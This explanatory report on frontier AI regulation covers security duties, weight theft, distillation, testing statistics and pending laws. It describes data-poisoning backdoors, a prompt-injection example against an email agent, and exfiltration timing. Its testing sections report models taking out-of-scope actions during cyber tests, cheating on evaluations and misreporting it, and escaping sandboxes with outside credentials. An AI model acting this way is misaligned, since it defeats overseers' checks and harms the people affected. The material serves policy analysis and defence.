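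The administration has also tried to limit state regulation. In a December 2025 executive order, the president directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

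The government used a more forceful power, export controls, against Anthropic in June 2026. After researchers found ways around the safeguards on the company's Mythos and Fable models, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed export licences for both models. Mills describes this as the first time the United States applied export controls directly to a model's weights. A January 2025 rule would have covered the weights of some closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

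Commerce needed no new law for this. Export regulations allow it to tell a single company, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular product needs a licence, without first changing the rules for everyone. In 2022 it used such letters to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China, and general rules followed weeks later.

Such a letter is quick, which helps when somebody discovers a serious weakness in a model that is already available. But it is a limited way to regulate security, because it controls where a product may go without setting a standard for how well the developer must protect it or how the model must behave domestically. It also binds only the company that receives it, so a rival with equally weak safeguards faces no restriction until it gets a letter too. Developers cannot tell from an individual letter how strong their safeguards must be to avoid one.

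### What Congress is considering

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the states and divides developers into three tiers. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the tests, which cover the previous 36 months:

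| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model; report critical incidents |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

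The spending test covers some companies that California's revenue test does not. A start-up that had spent $3 billion on AI development and earned $100 million would be a large developer under the bill but not under California's act. A laboratory with investors but almost no customers would fall outside the higher tiers of both.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would impose performance duties as well as disclosure duties. A new under secretary of commerce would write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. For very large developers, the outside assessor would judge whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

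One way to apply this definition is to compare expected values:

probability of benefit × size of benefit > probability of catastrophe × size of catastrophe.

Suppose a model will almost certainly bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. A less useful model with the same risk might fail. The test allows more valuable models to be more dangerous, and it doesn't account for who receives the benefits and who bears the damage. Both probabilities would also be hard to estimate.

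Breaching the ordinary duties would cost up to $1 million per violation per day. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development or use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Defying such an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

As introduced, the bill allows the under secretary to raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not to lower them. Raising them would keep ordinary models exempt as computing gets cheaper. But if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

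The bill's most disputed clause concerns preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for frontier models. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision that would make the federal rules a minimum standard and allow stricter state laws. It would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

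Other bills are narrower or at an earlier stage:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to keep the ability to shut their models down. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if offered to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Penalties reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.
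- The American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September, would make some federal requirements mandatory, in contrast to the voluntary approach of Order 14409.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to write guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. Its sponsors announced it on 9 September but had not formally introduced it a week later, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

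The Hugging Face intrusion prompted or influenced several of these proposals, but the Kill Switch Act, which its sponsors introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, appears not to cover it. The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes red-teaming and other structured testing, and it applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam has tried to address the problem more directly by adding containment rules to the FRONTIER Act.

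None of these bills has become law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible floor vote in December. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They will probably want more than the current compromise, but they will need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump is hostile to anything that could hinder the industry. The law firm Crowell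 & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain.

### Plans in California, Australia and Britain

California may move first. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight, an emergency power to shut down AI systems, and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). The plan would add performance requirements to a law that now mainly requires disclosure.

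Australia's government announced its own plan on 10 November, after OpenAI agents got into a government health website. Under the plan, frontier companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and adapt to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties".

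Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the plan has no draft legislation, threshold, starting date or penalty amounts. Depending on the drafting, the duty to maintain security controls could become a demanding technical standard or little more than a duty to have a policy.

Britain could regulate frontier models through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a general security measure. The version the government introduced in November 2025 covered data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. It contained no duties specific to frontier models, so regulating them through the bill would require amendments.

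The duties in these laws and plans fall into five groups, and one regime may appear in several.

| What the developer has to do | Laws already passed | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate voluntarily or consult guidance | Order 14409 and the White House accord (neither is a statute) | Stop Rogue AI Act |
| Publish a plan and follow it | California, New York, Illinois | FRONTIER Act, Australia |
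| Let outsiders check its compliance or its safeguards | Illinois | FRONTIER Act, Newsom's plan, Australia |
| Meet a minimum standard | EU, with risk limits that developers set themselves | FRONTIER Act, Newsom's plan, probably Australia |
| Restrict or stop a model on government orders | EU | FRONTIER Act, AI Kill Switch Act, Newsom's plan |

### Whether disclosure is enough

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A rule written for chatbots might have required tests of how models answer dangerous questions but not containment of an agent with internet access. Developers would have spent money on the prescribed tests while the new danger went unregulated. A duty to publish and follow a plan can adapt more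 easily because the developer can revise the plan as its models change.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes a dilemma in which acting before there is enough evidence may entrench ineffective rules, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this by making companies, which have much of the expertise, disclose what they know so that governments can write better rules later. Ziosi and colleagues treat disclosure as a first stage and accept that California will need to strengthen its system for assessing models.

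The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had taken the opposing view in November 2025, calling SB 53 a good first step but inadequate as a federal standard. ARI argued that a company could announce that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks and still comply, and that the act itself would not require a company to reduce a serious risk it identified in a model already in use. ARI also objected that the act has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

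Illinois's audits check whether companies follow their plans, but they don't make up for the lack of a minimum standard for those plans. If a company follows a weak plan, the auditor can report only that it complied. Public criticism may push companies towards better plans, though it works best on those that care about their reputation. Developers may also redact details from what they publish to protect trade secrets or security.

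ARI's objection is strongest where good practice is well understood. Limiting who can copy a model's weights and disconnecting test environments from the internet are established security measures, and a regulator could require them without predicting what the next model will do. There is less basis for a fixed standard on how a model must behave, since nobody yet has a reliable way to show that it will behave the same in every deployment. Requiring developers to disclose their methods and results is more defensible for model behavior, at least until the methods improve.

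Another advantage of minimum standards for model weights and test environments is that inspectors can check compliance in advance. For example, they can check whether a sandbox has a route to the internet before a test begins, whereas a company's promise to respond to incidents helps only if somebody notices one.

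## Protecting a model from theft, tampering and manipulation

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards or monitoring. Copying also leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice a theft for some time, or ever. Security duties for frontier developers therefore focus on preventing theft of the weights. They do less to stop people from corrupting a model during training or manipulating it through the documents and web pages it reads.

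### What the law requires

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not define "adequate". Most of the detail comes from the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice.

Under the Code, a developer writes a Security Goal, which names the attackers its defences should stop. It must cover insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any others the developer expects, given what its models can do now and may soon be able to do. The developer then adopts measures that meet the goal. The Code is much stricter about these measures than about which attackers they must withstand. An appendix lists the measures in some detail, including a register of every device that stores weights,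 strong encryption, background checks and a review of access rights at least every six months. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

California's SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they secure their model weights, and does not prescribe a list of controls. In AGORA's text, this requirement covers protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by staff or outsiders.

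The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same clause. The duty to publish a framework begins in January 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Act also requires an annual audit, in which the auditor may see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls. This is especially useful for weight security, because a company has good reason to keep the details of its defences out of a public document. Readers of the published framework may learn only that the company restricts access to its weights, while the auditor can find out how many people have access.

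### RAND's five levels and what developers claim

Developers still describe their security in terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, published by RAND, an American research organisation. The report defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop, and describes roughly what resources that attacker has.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget |
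|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | A hundred experts, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand experts, several years | Up to $1 billion |

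The top security level, SL5, goes far beyond ordinary corporate security. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns it into requirements for data centres and assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claims strong protection against most attackers who do not work for a state, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. The claim excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines that last group broadly, as any insider who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. The claim therefore does not cover an engineer who maintains those systems every day. The claimed protection is roughly level 3 on RAND's scale, without much of that level's protection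 against insiders.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each dangerous capability. Models that could greatly help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation should have level "2+", which adds defences against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's second level. A model that substantially accelerates AI development should have level 3, and one that could replace any of Google's AI research teams should have level 4. The company follows RAND's goals for each level but not its list of measures.

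Google accepts that state hackers might want a model with strong cyber abilities, but it recommends only security level 2+ for such a model. It expects defenders to adapt after a theft and thinks stronger security would hold back innovation too much. Google may also use less security than it recommends if it matches the security of other developers' similar models. If every developer reasoned this way, they could all remain at the level of the weakest. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new level but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement.

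Both companies argue that strong weight security is of limited use unless their competitors adopt it too. Anthropic once committed to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some of those commitments make sense only if others match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. Anthropic recommends RAND's security level 4 for the whole industry. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is surprised that the company would not at least try to do what it thinks everyone should have to do.

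The companies' argument has some merit, because a thief needs only one badly protected model of a given ability. But it also supports a legal minimum for security, which would bind all competitors at once.

### How developers guard the weights

The simplest control is to let fewer people and programs reach the weights. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve each request for access. Staff with privileged accounts must log in again every hour, and the systems reject even valid credentials if the request comes from an unapproved network. Someone who steals an engineer's password still needs an approved device, an approved location and a colleague's consent.

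Encryption protects the weights on disks and in transit. Protecting them in use is harder, because an ordinary processor has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, and an administrator of the machine might then copy them from memory. Confidential computing addresses this with a protected area inside the chip. The chip produces a cryptographic proof of which software it is about to run. A separate key server checks the proof and releases the decryption key only if the software is on an approved list. The chip then decrypts the weights inside the protected area, where even the machine's administrator cannot read them. The Code of Practice expects developers to use this technique "as appropriate". The technique does not help if the approved software has a flaw that leaks the weights.

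To guard against insiders with legitimate access, the Code lists background checks for employees and contractors, training in recognising suspicious colleagues, and periodic tests of staff integrity. It also treats models as possible insiders, since an agent with access to the developer's systems might copy its own weights or sabotage a training run. The Code's safeguard against a model copying its weights is to run it in a sandbox.

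Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of January 2027 for keeping central records of all critical development work. AI would then search these records for worrying behaviour by staff or models.

Caps on outgoing data make use of the size of the weights. The time a thief needs is

time = size of the files in bits ÷ transfer rate.

Two terabytes of weights are 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If the network limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits (10⁷ bits) a second, transferring them takes at least 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 18.5 days. At a gigabit a second, it would take just under four and a half hours.

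A cap like this need not slow down customers much, because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. Ten megabits a second is enough to send about 300,000 tokens of text each second, assuming four bytes per token. But the cap only delays a thief, who can still take the whole model if nobody notices the unusual stream of data for three weeks. If the thief manages to compress the weights to a quarter of their size, the theft takes less than five days. The cap also doesn't stop an employee from carrying out the weights on a disk, which is why the Code requires physical inspections too.

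A more drastic solution is to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection, but Anthropic doubts that this will be feasible within the next one to two years. Its roadmap gives a target date of July 2027 for its main programme of security improvements. In the same roadmap, the company says AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of that year. It also warns that it cannot guarantee any specific level of protection against future attackers.

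### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, Anthropic's office software was much easier to break into than its model systems. Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up only months old, was taking part in the company's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's researchers tried for several days to break in and failed. They then deployed AI agents, which found a way in through third-party business software in under 12 hours.

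The agents accessed meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages, some of them about Anthropic's most advanced models. They also accessed contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners. They did not access the weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic switched off the affected services and restored them only after the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws.

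The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to a minimum. Both have an interest in how the findings are seen. Cathedral sells AI-based security to the US government, so an alarming report helps advertise its services, while Anthropic benefits from a reassuring one. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for The Washington Post and concluded that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

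Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. By then the agents had had time to read salaries and transcripts. An alert within a day is early enough to interrupt an 18-day transfer of model weights but too late to prevent the copying of a few pages of text.

Those pages may be valuable too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and design knowledge behind AI models. A developer cannot lock up this knowledge like a file of weights, because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a spy might learn a method from a short conversation. The study identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposes another five security levels. The California and Illinois clauses on weights do not cover it, though a thief with enough computing power might use it to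 build a comparable model.

OpenAI has had similar trouble. In July, three researchers from a company called Hacktron AI got from its public developer forum to its internal code repository in under 72 hours, Infobae reports. They spent less than $3,000 on AI use. In October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. None of these events involved the theft of a model. But Hacktron's time and money were closer to RAND's second level than its third, which suggests that attackers can do more with the same budget than they could when Nevo and colleagues drew up their scale.

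People can also misuse a restricted model without stealing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key for models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but learned of it only from an outside tip.

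### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation transfers a model's abilities without access to its weights. Someone sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The new model usually reproduces only part of the original, mainly in the areas the questions covered. It won't necessarily refuse the requests the original refuses, because whoever collects the answers can leave out the refusals.

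Developers routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but they object when competitors distill those models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Many honest customers exceed the average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a limit on each account would have caught little. The developer has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or very similar questions. By the summer, such accusations had become part of the American debate about banning Chinese open-weight models, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes.

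No law covered here contains an explicit duty to prevent distillation. The California and Illinois clauses concern the transfer or modification of weights, and distillation leaves the weights where they are. The Code of Practice is less clear, because its security commitment extends to "unauthorised access", which might include fraudulent accounts. It also recommends limiting how fast a model can produce output, but the stated purpose is to stop somebody from extracting the weights.

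Two arguments support leaving distillation to contracts and trade policy. Unlike theft of the weights, distillation uses the same answers that paying customers receive, so a strict duty to prevent it would mean watching customers more closely or giving them less. Such a duty would also protect the developer's commercial position as well as public safety. The case for a duty is stronger where the copied abilities are dangerous, because the copy may lack safeguards and its makers may publish its weights.

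### Tampering with training

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data to change what the model learns. An attacker can do this without breaking into the developer's systems, because developers collect much of their data from the public web.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack in *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*. They replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training set with medical misinformation, and models trained on the result were more likely to produce harmful medical statements than models trained on clean data. The poisoned models scored just as well on the standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would not have noticed. The researchers caught 91.9% of the harmful content by comparing the models' statements with a database of established medical relationships, but few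 other subjects have such a well-organised body of facts to check against.

Poisoned data can also install a hidden trigger, often called a backdoor. The model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, then does what the attacker intended. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, adding a small number of documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack did not work reliably with 100 documents.

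Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of a model's training data, which would make larger models safer because they train on more data. For the largest model in this experiment, the poisoned share was only about 0.00016%.

Poisoned documents are also hard to screen for because they are so rare. The largest model learned from about 260 billion tokens. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, there were about 260 million of them, and the 250 poisoned ones made up roughly one in a million. A filter that wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the harmless documents would raise about 260,000 false alarms.

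The experiment does not prove that anyone could do the same to a frontier model, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, today's leading models are much larger, and later training may weaken a trigger. But ordinary testing can't rule out a hidden trigger, since a test that doesn't include the phrase won't set it off.

The law does little to protect training data from tampering. The Code of Practice includes checking training data for signs of tampering among its measures against insiders. Elsewhere it mentions filtering training data, but only as an example of a possible safety measure. California's clause on unauthorised modification protects the finished weights, and it is doubtful whether the clause covers a poisoned web page that the developer's own software collected.

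### Instructions planted in what a model reads

Prompt injection manipulates a trained model while it is in use. A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one stream of tokens, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish an instruction from text that looks like one. For example, if an agent is sorting a company's email and a message contains an instruction to forward the contract folder to an outside address, the agent may treat that instruction as part of its task, and the user may never see it.

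*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a large public competition in which participants tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios. They messaged the agents directly or planted instructions in material that the agents read. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3%. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, and larger or more capable models were not much more resistant. The models tested are now old, but an attacker is still much more likely to succeed with repeated attempts than with one.

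If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A defence that stops 99 attacks out of 100 is weak against an attacker who can try 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reducing the success rate per attempt from 1% to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but it rises back to about 63% if the attacker makes 1,000 attempts.

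Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that resists one version of an attack often resists similar ones. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a test with strong injection attacks in which a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 99%, but the measured figure was 63%. That is still far too high for an agent with access to a company's bank account.

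Detecting failed attacks can protect a model more than making it slightly more resistant. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of setting off an alert that gets the attacker permanently blocked. However long the attacker continues, the chance of succeeding before the block is 1 in 6. This works if the attacker cannot return under another name and somebody acts on the alert. Deployers can also limit the damage from a successful attempt by giving agents few permissions and requiring a person to approve payments or outgoing files.

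### Robustness rules and security standards

The EU AI Act addresses manipulation most directly in Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must guard against attacks such as data poisoning and deceptive inputs. But the article applies only to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure, and a frontier model is not high-risk merely because it is powerful. The EU has postponed these requirements from August 2026 to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

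Suppose a software company builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model. Article 15 makes the company responsible for the tool's resistance to attack. The company can test the tool with planted instructions and restrict what it may do, but can't inspect the trillions of tokens the model was trained on. The model's developer could inspect them, but has no duty under Article 15 unless it also provides the tool.

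Voluntary standards cover more of an AI system's life cycle, from design to disposal. The UK government published a Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025, with 13 principles for developers, operators and others. ETSI, a European standards body, turned them into a technical specification that April and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard requires organisations to keep track of their models and data, secure their suppliers, test before release and monitor the system in use. The threats it addresses include data poisoning and planted instructions.

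Buyers can write these documents into contracts, but they set a baseline for AI systems in general and don't require a developer to withstand the state hackers in RAND's upper levels. They also don't settle what Article 15 demands, because the EU has asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards that support it.

### Where the duties stop

The main uncertainty in the EU's rule is still what counts as adequate. A developer can make its Security Goal easier to meet by naming only modestly capable opponents, and the AI Office would then have to argue that the company should have expected more capable ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes that federal agencies set formal standards, including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them.

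Anthropic abandoned the required lists of controls in its earlier policies because it found them too rigid. A regulator could avoid some of this rigidity by specifying the attacker a developer must withstand instead of the controls it must use. For example, it might require developers to protect the weights of their most capable models against a criminal group with a million dollars and several months, then hire a team with similar resources to try to steal them. Developers could choose their own defences, and the test result would be easier to judge than a written description of those defences. The regulator would need to revise the standard regularly because AI agents are making attacks cheaper.

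A company's unreleased models are often its most capable. The Code's security commitment covers a model's whole life, including development, but the developer doesn't have to give the AI Office its report on the model, with the Security Goal and the measures that meet it, until it places the model on the market, and sometimes has up to 15 working days after that. Until it reports, the developer may be the only one who knows how well it protects the weights. California's rules are better on this point, because they require large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But California treats the theft of an unreleased model as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for federal rules would count the theft even if no one was harmed.

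The Code's duty to protect a model's weights ends when the developer publishes them. The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, so the exemption will cover more closed models as open-weight models improve. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one they can download for free. But it also removes the Code's measures against sabotage, which makes less sense. An attacker who plants a hidden trigger in a closed model can harm a hospital that uses it, even if a better model is public.

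## What testing before release can establish

The EU requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and California requires large developers to explain how they identify dangerous capabilities. One clear example in testing is enough to show that a model can do something harmful. Showing that a model will not do something is much harder, because a developer may see a few thousand runs before release, while customers produce billions afterwards.

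### How an evaluation works

Testers choose a version of the model, a harness, a set of tasks and a number of runs. They also decide which tools the model may use and which safeguards stay on. They then record what the model does, score each run and draw a conclusion from the scores.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. It had internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. A program can easily score such a task by checking whether the model submitted the right flag. But in 9 of the 43 runs, the model also took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations, which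 a score based only on flags would have missed.

Flags measure a model's capability, or what it can do, while the out-of-scope actions are evidence of its propensity, or what it tends to do. Testers usually measure capability under favourable conditions, with good tools and no safeguards, to find out the most the model could achieve. To measure propensity, they need conditions that resemble real use.

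Cheating can distort a capability score, because a model that finds the answer online looks like a better hacker than it is. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), AISI put five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated in some of them, for instance by looking up answers online or probing the evaluation software. When testers asked about the cheating, the models both described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore used another model to search for cheating, alongside manual review. That model may miss cases, so AISI treats its counts as lower bounds.

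Interpreting a test result often takes more judgement than scoring the test. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could help people with difficult biological work. Graders estimated that participants would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with the earlier Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's next biological threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what result would have changed it. If a developer doesn't specify that result in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether the model could have failed the test.

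### The rule of three

Suppose a developer runs a test n times and sees no failures. If every run fails with the same probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of this clean result is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. To find the rate at which it would happen only 5% of the time, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

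For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a model shows no failures in n independent tests, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because a rate above 3/n would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
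|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

After 10,000 test runs without a failure, a developer cannot rule out 3,000 failures in 10 million uses. That might be acceptable if a failure is a clumsy translation, but not if it is a deleted database. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10 million, the developer needs about 30 million clean runs. If each run is an hour-long agent task, the runs would take more than 3,400 years in total. A developer could run many copies at once, but would still have to pay for all of them and check the results.

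A single failure in n test runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developer then retrains the model to remove the fault, the earlier clean runs are evidence about the new model only if the retraining changed little else.

The result is also weaker if the monitor or grader catches only a share r of the failures, because the bound becomes 3/(r × n). If it catches half, 10,000 runs with no detected failures are consistent with up to 6,000 failures in 10 million uses.

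Repeating the same tasks also adds less evidence than it seems to. A developer that runs 100 tasks 100 times each has 10,000 runs but has tested only 100 situations. If the model always fails in certain situations and never in others, a clean result on 100 randomly chosen tasks shows only that the bad situations make up less than about 3% of use, however often the developer repeated each task.

### Whether tests resemble use

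The rule of three says something about real use only if the test runs are a random sample of it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write this assumption as

D_eval = D_deploy,

where D_eval is the distribution of requests in the test and D_deploy the distribution after release. In practice the two differ. Customers think of tasks that the testers did not, and attackers rewrite a request until it works. The settings and software around the model may differ as well. A trial with a small group of real users brings the two distributions closer together, but it cannot capture how use will change later.

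Even a small difference between test requests and real ones can cause a developer to miss many failures. Suppose 1% of real requests involve a kind of accounting software that no test includes, and the model makes a damaging change in 1% of those cases. That produces about 1,000 failures in 10 million uses, and the developer could run its existing test 30 million times without seeing any of them.

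Some tests are deliberately unlike ordinary use. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in the following shares of scenarios:

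| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

A stress test like this is useful for finding faults and comparing models, but its figures do not predict how often the models would do this for customers, whose tasks seldom require an escape. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is only about four scenarios, so the two performed about the same.

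### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

The rule of three uses only whether each run failed. Jones and colleagues get more information from each request by estimating how close the model came to failing. Because a model's output varies, a request that it refuses 999 times may still produce dangerous instructions the next time. The researchers call the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour that request's elicitation probability.

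Their method has five steps:

1. Collect a sample of requests like those expected after release, for example 1,000 attempts to obtain instructions for making a poison gas.
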